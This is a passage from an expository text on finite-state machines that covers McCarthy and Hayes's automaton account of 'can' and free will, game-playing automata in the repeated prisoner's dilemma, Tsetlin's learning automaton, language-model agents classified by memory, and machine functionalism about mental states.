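Most people would give the same answers about the visitor. The answer about the turnstile is stranger, since a station manager would probably say it *can't* open without a coin. We usually treat a turnstile's behavior as fixed and a visitor's as open, but the definition treats the behavior of whichever machine we ask about as open. McCarthy and Hayes claim only that their "can" matches everyday usage in many cases.

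They use the same cut to define causation. *p* caused π if changing *p*'s output would have prevented π. By this test, the turnstile's "hold" and the visitor's failure to pay each cause the visitor to stay outside. The test gives the wrong answer for two locked turnstiles, one behind the other. Changing the output of only one would still leave the visitor outside, so neither would count as a cause.

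The cut also gives meaning to some sentences about what would have happened. To interpret "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit," we ask whether the match lights in a system where we cut the line from the speaker's head and send the signals for striking. McCarthy and Hayes thought a program would need such sentences to learn from its mistakes.

### Does this give a deterministic machine alternatives?

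From a given situation, the system *S* has one future, while *S*ᵖ has one for each sequence of signals that could be sent. "The turnstile can let the visitor in" is about *S*ᵖ and "it never will" is about *S*, so both can be true even though both systems are deterministic.

McCarthy and Hayes defend the use of *S*ᵖ by considering a program that decides by reasoning. Its output depends on the result of that reasoning, which it has not computed in advance. So it is appropriate for the program to assume it can do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

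The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued for something similar in 1988, in an argument that David Sher restated on the mailing list AIList Digest (1988). McDermott argued that a planner has to leave its own actions out of its model of the future, because planning would be unnecessary if the model contained them. Sher objected that a chess player does include such actions, as in "if he moves there, I will move my knight or my bishop". But this thought still leaves the player's later move open, and *S*ᵖ has a free input for that move as well as for the next one. The objection is stronger if the player predicts a definite reply of their own, because the model then has to include part of the player's own rules.

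This defence covers only machines that deliberate. The turnstile does not deliberate, and its table shows directly that it outputs "hold" in the Locked state. The definition still applies to it, because it covers anything with an output line. For the turnstile, "can" describes what its signals would bring about, and there is no point of view from which the choice of signal is still open.

Even if a machine deliberates, this may not be the kind of alternative people care about. John Cugini made this point on the same mailing list, in *AIList V6 #95* (1988). He says everyone agrees that if he chooses to buy chocolate, he will succeed. He calls this "effective will" and says the real issue is whether internal constraints make the choice itself inevitable. In a deterministic automaton they do, because the state and the input determine the output.

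McCarthy accepted this but denied that it mattered for his question. In a letter headed *Free will and determinism* (1984), he writes that philosophers concentrate on "could have" because they are interested in praise and blame. A robot mostly needs "can", to list the objectives it could achieve from now on. His 2000 paper takes the compatibilist position, that free will is compatible with determinism, and gives the example of East Germany, which denied its citizens choices but not the freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

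Indeterminism would not obviously give a machine free will. Cugini thought indeterminism necessary but conceded that a robot that turns left or right according to a random microscopic event would not have free will. The physicist Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, argues that no test could distinguish an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton. This is plausible, because for any single finite record of inputs and outputs, some deterministic machine with enough states can reproduce it.

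In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2024) uses a different criterion for whether a system has alternatives. On his account, explaining what a system does by its goals and beliefs already assumes that it has several options, evaluates them and picks one. A system therefore has alternatives if we can't do without this kind of explanation, even if its algorithms are deterministic. This excludes the turnstile, because its four table entries explain everything it does.

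The 1969 definition is best read as an account of what depends on a machine's output. It does this well, and it gives a deliberating program a consistent way to compare its options. It does not show that a machine could have produced a different output from the same state and input, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that having alternatives requires this.

### When signals come in from outside

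The definition assumes a closed system. McCarthy and Hayes extend the definition in two ways to systems that also receive outside inputs. In the first, *can*_a, a single sequence of outputs has to achieve the goal whatever the outside inputs are. In the second, *can*_b, the outputs may depend on the inputs that *p* receives, so it is enough that some automaton in *p*'s place would achieve the goal for all outside inputs.

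In one example, a lock has an arrow that points left or right at each step, depending on an outside input. The lock opens if the machine's next turn follows the arrow. No fixed sequence of turns is certain to open it, because the arrow might point the opposite way from the machine's turn every time, so *can*_a is false. A machine that copies the arrow opens the lock on the first attempt, so *can*_b is true.

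In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was preferable. By 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

### Place and make-up

A machine that always turns left will fail to open the lock for as long as the arrow points right. *Can*_b is still true of it, because the definition requires only that *some* automaton in its place would succeed. Similarly, if a fault made the turnstile send "hold" in both states, it would still count as able to let the visitor in under the original definition, because we cut the line before its rules have any effect. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledge that ability then depends on a machine's place in the system and not on its make-up, and that this is counter-intuitive when the machine is a person.

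They reply that a person is made up of several automata, and that we can cut the lines between them at different depths. They consider three cuts:

- *At the joints.* This answers questions such as whether someone can fit through a hole. It also implies that the person can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some sequence of joint movements would do it.
- *Where nerve signals reach the muscles.* The limits of the muscles now count, so the person can't jump over the building. But anyone can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would achieve it.
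- *At an "organ of will".* This imagined part makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the President's private telephone number now can't dial it, although they could dial those digits if asked to.

The deeper we cut, the more of the person's make-up stays in the system and limits what the free signals can achieve. The same is true of a turnstile whose latch motor has burnt out. It can still let the visitor in if we cut the line between motor and latch, but not if we cut the line between controller and motor, because the burnt-out motor is then part of the system.

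Even treating the will as separate from the rest of the person does not account for "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". One could keep narrowing the notion until a person can do only what they actually do, but then the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion and that people use several, sometimes in the same sentence. In a 1984 letter, McCarthy stands by the definition but admits that the paper was open to "carping" because it did not make clear enough that different uses of "can" need different systems of automata.

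This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the question "Can the turnstile let the visitor in?" without an answer until someone chooses where to divide the system into parts, and the definition gives no rule for this. The idea of an organ of will is also weak, since McCarthy conceded in 2000 that it has no precise definition and presumably matches no specific part of the brain. The choice of parts matters because someone who treated all the heads of the people in a room as one machine and all their bodies as another would get different answers.

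### McCarthy's later papers on free will

The 2000 paper opens with a remark by McCarthy's daughter at the age of four: "I can, but I won't." It divides free will into two aspects. The external aspect is the set of results that an agent *P* can achieve in a situation *s*:

*Poss*(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | *Can*(*P*, *x*, *s*)}

The introspective aspect is the agent's knowledge of its *Poss* set. The turnstile's *Poss* set includes letting in visitors who have not paid, but the turnstile has no knowledge of the set. McCarthy thought finite automata were useful only for the external aspect. He used sentences of logic to represent an agent's knowledge of its own options.

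A typical chess program lists its legal moves, scores each one and plays the move with the highest score. In McCarthy's view, this gives the program a little free will. A human player can also think about the set of moves as a whole, for instance by noticing that the opponent is "cramped" and has few moves that are not disastrous.

He also says that an automobile has no free will. This does not follow from the external aspect alone, since cutting a car's output lines would give it a large *Poss* set. The chess program differs because it *considers* alternatives, which is a fact about its inner workings.

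McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, makes this the criterion. A system has simple deterministic free will if one part of it works out the possible actions and their consequences, and another part picks the action with the most preferred consequences and does it. With two actions, the rule is:

*Choose*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), otherwise *a*₂

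*Result* gives the outcome of each action but not which action will occur, so on its own it describes a world with several possible futures. The preference determines which one happens. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can end up with two million dollars or one million and prefers to be richer. The whole process is deterministic, but one part of it, *Result*, is a model in which both outcomes are possible.

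By this standard, the turnstile has no free will, because it reacts directly to a coin or a push without comparing outcomes. McCarthy had changed his position since 1969, when he held that what a machine can do depends on its place in a system. In 2002, he held that whether a machine has free will depends on its structure, so a program that looks up every noughts-and-crosses move in a table does not have it, even if it plays exactly like one that calculates ahead.

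McCarthy proposes an experiment to find out whether apes have free will in this sense. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, and lands in front of either this ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If training on 32 of them enabled the ape to succeed on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape predicts the bounces. Success would rule out a memorised list of settings, but the ape could still be using a short rule that gives the right lever position without any prediction.

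### Memory left in the surroundings

The surroundings can also give a machine memory that it lacks inside. A turnstile that credits every coin, however many come in, needs infinitely many states if it has to do the counting itself. Now put a tray of tokens beside it, with a sensor that reports whether the tray is empty:

| Input | Tray | Action |
|---|---|---|
| coin | empty or not | add a token |
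| push | not empty | remove a token and admit |
| push | empty | refuse |

After two coins and three pushes, this turnstile has let two people through and blocked the third. If the tray has no size limit, the turnstile will correctly credit any number of coins. The controller has only one state because nothing in its table depends on an internal condition.

This is consistent with the theorem about which behaviours a finite-state agent can carry out. The controller now observes the tray as well as the coins and pushes, and its behaviour is trivial as a response to all three. The behaviour has infinitely many classes of histories only when it is treated as a response to coins and pushes alone.

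A finite-state machine can use its surroundings as memory if its actions change them, the changes last, and later observations reveal them. The surroundings must also have unlimited room if the machine is to do more than it could with internal states alone. A tray that holds at most *k* tokens has *k* + 1 states. The controller and the tray therefore have *k* + 1 joint states, the same number that an ordinary turnstile needs internally to track a credit capped at *k*.

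A machine with two states and an unlimited tray of tokens can check whether a sequence of digits contains as many zeros as ones, which no finite-state machine can do alone. The state records which digit is ahead, and the tokens record by how much. A Turing machine extends this idea by replacing the tray with an unlimited tape, on which a finite controller reads and writes symbols, moving one square at a time. The controller is therefore also a finite-state agent in surroundings that preserve its marks.

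### Language-model agents and their memory

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, apply this division to agents built on language models. In their model, the program around the language model has a finite set of control states and determines which moves are available at each step. The language model picks one of these moves, possibly at random. What distinguishes one kind of agent from another is the memory that lasts between steps. They illustrate three kinds with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500:

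| Lasting memory | Design of the booking agent | Possible interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | fills in a destination, date and budget, then confirms and books | a regular set, which a finite-state machine can recognise |
| A stack, where the last item in is the first out | interrupts the trip plan to check a calendar, then returns to it | a context-free set, which needs a stack |
| Unlimited, with reading and writing in any order | collects notes and files and rereads them at will | a recursively enumerable set, which a Turing machine can list |

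The first version of the paper claimed that these kinds of agent are equivalent to finite automata, automata with a stack and Turing machines. In the second version, the theorems about the three classes cover only which sequences of observations and actions are possible, and two agents with the same possible sequences may still differ greatly in which ones are likely. The first version also classed ReAct, a loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, with Turing machines. The second no longer classifies popular designs by name, and a ReAct-style agent may count as finite-state if its notes are bounded and it rereads only a fixed window of them.

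An agent's class affects how it can be checked before anyone uses it. If its memory is bounded and an analyst has probabilities for how the language model and its tools behave, the analyst can calculate the chance that the agent books a flight without the customer's confirmation. If its memory is unlimited, no general method can answer such questions, so the analyst has to impose a step limit or study a finite approximation.

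Koohestani and colleagues extend the model to groups of agents. A group of finite-state agents that take turns is still finite-state, and each of its joint states is a combination of the agents' individual states. If the same agents can all read and write an unlimited store, together they can simulate a Turing machine.

It is hard to know what memory an actual agent has. Koohestani and colleagues note that the text in a language model's prompt also serves as memory, and that their finite-state and stack models apply only if no other information affects the agent's control decisions. Their classification also excludes the computational power of external tools. A booking agent with a few slots to fill in looks finite-state, but if it can add entries to the customer's calendar and read them back later, the calendar serves as memory, like the tray of tokens.

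## Machines that play games and learn from penalties

Economists have studied finite-state machines that play repeated games against one another, in which their moves bring gains and losses. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied machines that receive rewards and penalties at random and end up with fewer penalties than they would by acting at random.

### Strategies as Moore machines

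In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs to a player:

| The player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 0 each and two cooperators get 2 each. If the game is repeated, a player can make each move depend on what the other did before. Rubinstein represents such a strategy as a Moore machine whose output is the player's own move and whose input is the other player's move. Three of the best-known strategies need one or two states:

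| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Friendly (start) | cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| | Punishing | defect | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Friendly (start) | cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| | Punishing | defect | Punishing | Punishing |
| Always defect | Only | defect | Only | Only |

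Tit for tat has the same table as the Moore version of the turnstile, with cooperation in place of a coin and defection in place of a push. They differ only in their starting state, since a new turnstile is locked and tit for tat begins by cooperating.

When tit for tat meets always defect, it loses a point in the first round while its opponent gains three. From the second round on, both defect and get nothing, so after ten rounds the totals are −1 and 3. Rubinstein's game goes on forever, and he measures success by the long-run average payoff per round. Two finite machines always settle into a cycle, so the long-run average equals the average over that cycle, which here is 0 for both players.

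Two copies of tit for tat cooperate in every round and average 2 each. But if one defects once by accident, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns defecting from then on, averaging 1 each. After the same accident, two grim triggers soon defect permanently and average 0.

### What happens when states cost something

Rubinstein then supposes that players pay a fee for every state in their machine, whether or not the machine ever uses it. The fee is so small that a player always prefers the higher average payoff and counts states only to break a tie.

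If both players use tit for tat, each machine stays in Friendly forever and never enters Punishing. The first player can save a state by switching to a one-state machine that always cooperates, and the average payoff is still 2. Tit for tat is therefore not a best reply to itself, and neither is grim trigger, whose punishing state also goes unused.

The punishing state had made it unprofitable for the second player to defect. Against a machine that always cooperates, the second player does best by always defecting, which earns 3 a round. The first player's best reply is also to always defect. Neither player can then gain by changing machines, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 each.

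A punishing state can remain in equilibrium if the machines have to pass through it. Win-stay, lose-shift is a two-state machine that repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and changes it if the other player defected. If two copies start in the defecting state, both defect in the first round and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 2 each. A single-state machine can't average 2 against win-stay, lose-shift, because constant cooperation leaves it defecting forever and constant defection makes it alternate, for an average of 1.5. No larger machine gets more than 2, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium even though players prefer machines with fewer states, other things equal.

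Rubinstein rejects equilibria of this sort. After the first round, neither player will need the defecting state again, so each would like to drop it, and cooperation then unravels as before. His own solution, the semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player want to change machines at any stage of the game. He compares the unused threat to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

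What remains possible is a threat that uses states the machine needs anyway. Rubinstein's general construction has this as its simplest case:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | defect | Give | Take |
| Give | cooperate | Take | Take |

If one player starts in Take and the other in Give, they take turns exploiting each other. Each alternates between getting 3 and −1, averaging 1. A player who refuses to give keeps the other machine in Take, and both then get 0. Each player collects the 3 in the same state it uses to punish a refusal, so neither can save money by dropping that state.

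Rubinstein proves that in his solutions for this game the players either average 0 each or divide their time between the two outcomes in which one exploits the other, with both averages above 0. Mutual cooperation never occurs in the cycle. As part of the proof, he shows that both players must change their moves at the same time. If player 2 made the same move in two successive rounds while player 1's move changed, player 2 could merge the states used in those rounds and treat player 1's change as the signal to move on. So the cycle contains either only rounds in which the players' moves match or only rounds in which they differ.

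The remaining step is to rule out cycles of matching moves that include cooperation. In such a cycle, a defection can only send the opponent's machine to another point in the same cycle, because the machine has no spare states for punishment. The defecting player fails to gain only if the skipped part of the cycle would have given above-average payoffs. Rubinstein shows that this can't be true of every cooperative round.

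Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop the requirement that the machines stay optimal at every stage and study ordinary Nash equilibria, in which each player chooses a machine once. They consider symmetric games with two moves per player and long-run average payoffs, where players prefer a simpler machine only when payoffs are equal. They prove that every equilibrium payoff in these games lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, and that there are always equilibria with payoffs on the main diagonal. In the prisoner's dilemma, one diagonal joins mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the result allows the average payoff of 2 from win-stay, lose-shift.

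The restriction is still severe. In this game, one player could average 1.5 and the other 1, which is better for both than defecting. But equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals, so they must either be equal or add up to 2, which rules out 1.5 and 1. If states cost nothing, finite machines can sustain this payoff, because each can switch to permanent defection when the other departs from an agreed schedule. Any cost for states, however small, makes the payoff unsustainable. Rubinstein and Abreu consider this discontinuity striking.

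How far this applies to real decision makers depends on whether the number of states is a good measure of effort. Rubinstein calls the measure naive and suggests that a measure might also count the complexity of the transitions. He leaves out the effort of working out which machine to use, which for a person could easily exceed the effort of remembering to punish.

### A limit on states when the last round is known

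If both players know that the game has exactly *T* rounds, they defect in the last one because neither can be punished afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With unrestricted strategies, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round.

A limit on the size of machines can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, because defecting only in the last round requires counting. Against tit for tat in a 100-round game, the only way to do better than constant cooperation is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. Tit for tat cooperates for as long as the other machine does, so that machine's input never changes. With fewer than 100 states, it would be in a loop by the last round, and would defect too soon or not at all. If both players may use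 at most 99 states, tit for tat is therefore a best reply to itself, and two players who use it cooperate throughout.

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) gives a much stronger result, which allows machines with many more states than there are rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also by Neyman, restates the theorem. For any positive whole number *k*, there is a length *T*₀ such that the following holds for every game of *T* ≥ *T*₀ rounds. If the limits on the number of states in the two players' machines both lie between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, there is an equilibrium whose payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff for full cooperation. With *k* = 10, both players come within 0.1 of the cooperative payoff, and their machines may have as many as *T*¹⁰ states. The players may choose their machines at random, and there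 is no penalty for using more states within the limit.

The limits on the number of states can't be arbitrarily large. In a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds, a machine with 2ᵀ − 1 states can carry out any strategy, because it can have a separate state for each sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far. If both players are allowed that many states, the limit doesn't restrict them, and they defect in every round, as they would without it. A 100-round game would require about 10³⁰ states, so the theorem still allows limits that are generous by human standards.

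Rubinstein's cost for each state and Neyman's limit on the number of states have opposite effects on cooperation. Under Rubinstein's cost, a player drops a punishing state that is never used, which undermines cooperation in a game without end. Neyman's limit makes cooperation possible in a game with a known last round, because the players' machines are too small to exploit that round. Both assumptions are called "bounded rationality", so we can't predict the effect on cooperation from that term alone.

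### Inferring people's strategies from their moves

Experimenters can ask people for their strategies. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019), participants designed strategies that then played in their place, and the common designs included tit for tat and grim trigger. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023), participants could specify strategies that leave some moves to chance. A majority did so, and no deterministic machine can reproduce such strategies. Over time the participants' strategies became less random and moved towards tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect.

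Researchers can also infer a person's strategy from their moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced the usual method in 2011. It starts with a short list of candidate machines and assumes that each person follows one of them, but makes an error in each round with probability γ. If a machine predicts a person's move correctly in *a* rounds and incorrectly in *b* rounds, the probability of that record under that machine is (1 − γ)^*a* γ^*b*. The method then estimates γ and the share of people who follow each machine by choosing the values that make everybody's records most probable.

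If a person plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate against a partner who plays cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, tit for tat predicts all four of the person's moves. With γ = 0.1, it gives those moves a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Grim trigger gets the last move wrong and always cooperate gets the third wrong, so each gives 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Always defect gets three moves wrong and gives 0.0009.

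Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used this method on 234 people in British laboratories, who played either OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another person. Everyone played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after any round. Some people could send messages to their partner before every round, some only before the first round of each game, and some not at all. The estimated shares for three of the four groups were:

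| Machine | States | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 6% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 3 | 0% | 21% | 5% |

Chat's clearest effect was to nearly eliminate the always-defect strategy. It also raised the proportion of rounds in which people cooperated with the AI from 49% to 85%. In the fourth group, which chatted with the AI only before the first round of each game, grim trigger had the largest share, at 56%.

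Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. This conclusion is less secure. The difference in the use of tit for tat is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001), but the difference in the use of always cooperate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.062). The groups also played in different laboratories, and people could chat for 120 seconds with the AI but only 40 seconds with a person.

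The paper acknowledges a more basic difficulty. Until someone defects, always cooperate, tit for tat, grim trigger and the other two cooperative machines all predict the same moves. Only rounds that come after a defection can distinguish them, and these were just 16% of the rounds among people who chatted with the AI every round. If no one defects, an observer never sees the punishing state, which Rubinstein's players would drop because they never use it. A 40% share for always cooperate therefore means that these people's moves fit that machine, but many of them might have punished a defection if one had occurred.

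Another reason for caution is that no one stated a rule like tit for tat in messages between human partners, although the method assigned 40% of these people to that rule. They may have followed it without putting it into words, or chosen their moves in some other way that gave similar results.

For GPT-5.2, the same method gives tit for tat a 90% share without chat, 64% with chat every round, and 47% with chat only before the first round, when grim trigger rises to 43%. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these changes to the different moves the model faced rather than to a change in its strategy. A related project, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), builds on work that trains classifiers to recognise such strategies in noisy records of play between artificial agents, and applies the approach to language models. It also multiplies every payoff by the same number to test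 whether the stakes affect how much the models cooperate.

### Tsetlin's learning automaton

A game-playing machine responds to another player's moves. The machine that Tsetlin described in 1961 responds only to rewards and penalties. It chooses between two actions, A and B, and after each choice its surroundings return a penalty with a fixed probability that depends on the action, and otherwise a reward. The machine has no information about these probabilities. With two states for each action, its table is:

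| State | Action | Next state after a reward | Next state after a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | A | A2 | A1 |
| A1 | A | A2 | B1 |
| B1 | B | B2 | A1 |
| B2 | B | B2 | B1 |

A reward moves the machine deeper into its current action, or leaves it in place if it is already at the deepest state. A penalty moves it one step towards the other action. The machine needs two penalties in a row to get from A2 to B, so one unlucky result after a run of rewards doesn't make it switch. Versions with more states per action work the same way but can take more penalties before switching. With only one state per action, the machine repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a penalty. This is win-stay, lose-shift, with the other player's cooperation as the reward.

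Suppose action A brings a penalty with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.6. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 0.40 penalties per step. A machine with one state per action, which switches after each penalty, leaves A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. In the long run it leaves each equally often, so it spends three times as long in A as in B. Its average penalty is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30 per step.

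For two states per action, the same kind of balance must hold between every pair of neighbouring states:

- Between A1 and A2, rewards carry the machine one way with probability 0.8 and penalties carry it back with probability 0.2, so it spends four times as long in A2 as in A1.
- Between A1 and B1, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, so it spends three times as long in A1 as in B1.
- Between B1 and B2, they are 0.4 and 0.6, so it spends two-thirds as long in B2 as in B1.

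In every 50 steps, the machine therefore spends on average 36 in A2, 9 in A1, 3 in B1 and 2 in B2. That is 90% of its time in the better action. Extending the calculation to three states per action gives:

| Machine | Time spent in action A | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.40 |
| One state per action | 75% | 0.30 |
| Two states per action | 90% | 0.24 |
| Three states per action | about 97% | about 0.21 |

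As the number of states grows, the average penalty approaches 0.20, the same as for a machine that always chooses A. This depends on A being penalised less than half the time. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.8, the machine would move towards switching more often than away from it, even when choosing the better action. However many states it had, its average penalty would stay above 0.65, compared with 0.70 for random choice and 0.60 for always choosing the better action.

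Extra states also make the machine slower to adapt when its surroundings change. Suppose it is in the deepest state for A when the two probabilities are swapped, so that A now brings penalties with probability 0.6. A machine with one state per action takes fewer than two steps on average to try B. With three states per action it takes about 8, and with ten it takes about 40.

This can reasonably be called learning, because the machine comes to choose whichever action is penalised less and switches if the surroundings change. Its table stays fixed, and only its state changes, as the turnstile's does when someone inserts a coin. A machine can therefore learn from experience without changing its rules, provided the rules make its state depend on past results in the right way. The four-state machine stores only which of its four states it is in, with no estimate of either probability and no count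 of past penalties.

### Where the payoffs come from

The machine in this table receives one of two inputs, and it would make the same moves if we called them 0 and 1 instead of calling one a "penalty". Suppose we swap the names, so that "penalty" means the input that drives the machine deeper. The three-state version, which used to receive penalties in about 21% of its steps, now receives them in about 79%. We would then describe it as having learned to receive penalties, though nothing inside it has changed.

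Tit for tat is even further removed from its payoffs, because they aren't among its inputs. If each player lost five points for mutual cooperation instead of earning two, tit for tat would still cooperate with a copy of itself. Multiplying every payoff by ten couldn't change its play either, though it could change a language model's play if the prompt states the payoffs. In Rubinstein's theory, the preferences for higher average payoffs and fewer states belong to the players, who choose the machines and would replace tit for tat with one that has fewer states.

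Tsetlin's machine has a bias of its own, since its table makes it return to the action that more often produces one particular input. An observer could discover this bias without being told which input is the reward, and might use it to attribute a goal to the machine. But this input counts as a gain, and the other as a loss, only because Tsetlin named them that way.

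## Whether an internal state can be a desire

Calling S2, the drinks machine's state after one nickel, a desire for another nickel doesn't make it one, just as calling an input a "reward" doesn't make it a reward. Machine functionalism offers a theoretical basis for such labels by identifying mental states with states in a suitable machine table.

### Putnam's hypothesis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a theory of this kind for pain in *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967). He offered it as an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, like the hypothesis that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and not as a definition of the word "pain".

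His model is a probabilistic automaton with sensory inputs and motor outputs. A "Description" of a system is a true statement that it has distinct states, related to one another and to its inputs and outputs as some machine table requires. The hypothesis has four parts:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
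3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it is receiving some of them.

Putnam concedes that part 1 is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. He later based an argument against functionalism on a similar idea. He included part 3 to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

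The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on part 2, and on the words "of a certain kind". Putnam suggests the table must include something like a ranking of preferences and something like an ability to learn from experience. The organism also needs sensors that normally signal damage, and these signals must rank low among its preferences. The drinks machine has none of this. Tsetlin's four-state machine comes closer, especially if we connect its penalty input to a sensor for overheating. It then has a damage signal, drifts away from actions that set the signal off, and learns in a modest sense. Putnam would have to either accept that four states are enough for pain or say more about what "something like" requires. He admits the hypothesis is vague, but thinks the rival hypothesis, that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, is vaguer.

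Putnam's main argument against the theory that mental states are brain states is that it requires a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in nothing that can't feel pain. The general theory would fail if even one mental state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal. It is easier to expect that these animals have a similar organisation, since we already identify such states by how they work. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed aimed at drinking and changed once it had drunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers now think the brain-state theory can include more creatures than functionalists assume.

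Part 4 ties pain to a set of inputs, not to any single state. The simplest version of machine functionalism, illustrated by the drinks machine, is stricter because it holds that each psychological state is identical to one state in the organism's table.

### Defining two states at once

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block labels state S1 of a Coke machine "dime-desire" and state S2 "nickel-desire". He adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything. The functionalist claim is that a desire would have a place in a hypothetical, far more complex table, just as S2 has a place in the Coke machine's table.

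Because the table defines S1 and S2 partly by their relation to each other, the definition looks circular. The philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle by adapting a method of Frank Ramsey's. We write out the whole table as one sentence, replace the names of the states with variables, and claim that there are states that fit. For the drinks machine, being in S2 is being an *x* such that there are states *P* and *Q* for which:

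- if *x* is in *P* and receives a nickel, it emits nothing and goes into *Q*
- if *x* is in *P* and receives a dime, it emits a Coke and stays in *P*
- if *x* is in *Q* and receives a nickel, it emits a Coke and goes into *P*
- if *x* is in *Q* and receives a dime, it emits a Coke and a nickel and goes into *P*
- *x* is in *Q*

If *T*(*P*, *Q*) stands for the first four lines, the definition of S2 is ∃*P* ∃*Q* [*T*(*P*, *Q*) and *x* is in *Q*]. For S1, the last clause becomes "*x* is in *P*". Neither definition contains the names "S1" and "S2", and only the words "nickel", "dime" and "Coke" connect the definitions to the world.

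Functionalists propose treating the mind the same way. They start with a psychological theory that relates desires, beliefs and pains to one another and to what people perceive and do, then replace all its mental terms with variables at once. A desire is then whatever state has the relations that the theory assigns to desires.

### Mousetraps and vending machines

MIT's *Handout 8*, from the course Minds and Machines, contrasts two devices. A mousetrap is anything that would respond to a mouse by trapping it, however it works inside. The handout's vending machine sells Cokes for two quarters each and holds up to three of them. Its states record how many drinks are left (M3, M2 or M1) and how many quarters it has received towards the next one (I0 or I1). To be a machine of this type, a device must have inner states that affect one another, the coins and the Cokes in the right way. (In one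 example the handout leaves the machine in I1 after a sale, which would make the next Coke half price. It presumably means I0.)

Behaviourism is the view that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream is being disposed to reach for one when somebody offers it. Block repeats a standard objection, that people who want an ice cream will reach for it only if they believe it is ice cream and not axle grease, and only if they don't want even more to lose weight. The desire therefore has no characteristic behaviour of its own. Functionalists accept this and include those other beliefs and desires in the definition of the desire.

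The two devices differ less than the handout suggests. A behaviourist could define S2 as the state in which a nickel would make the drinks machine produce a Coke, since this isn't true in S1. In any machine without redundant states, any two states give different outputs for some sequence of inputs, so dispositions are enough to tell them apart.

Behaviourism and functionalism can disagree about a machine with states that its responses can't distinguish, like the turnstile with the useless Overpaid state. A behaviourist has no reason to count Unlocked and Overpaid as two states, but a functionalist who requires the states to be distinct, as Putnam's Description does, counts both. (Without that requirement, an ordinary turnstile would satisfy the longer table too, with its Unlocked state counting as both Unlocked and Overpaid.) Putnam gives a similar human example, a community of perfect actors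 who feel pain but have exactly the same dispositions as people who don't. If such people are possible, pain can't be a set of dispositions.

The theories also disagree about whether mental states cause behaviour. The behaviourist Gilbert Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking, and he thought of mental states in the same way. Functionalists hold that a desire is a real state that is caused by inputs and helps cause behaviour.

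### One state at a time

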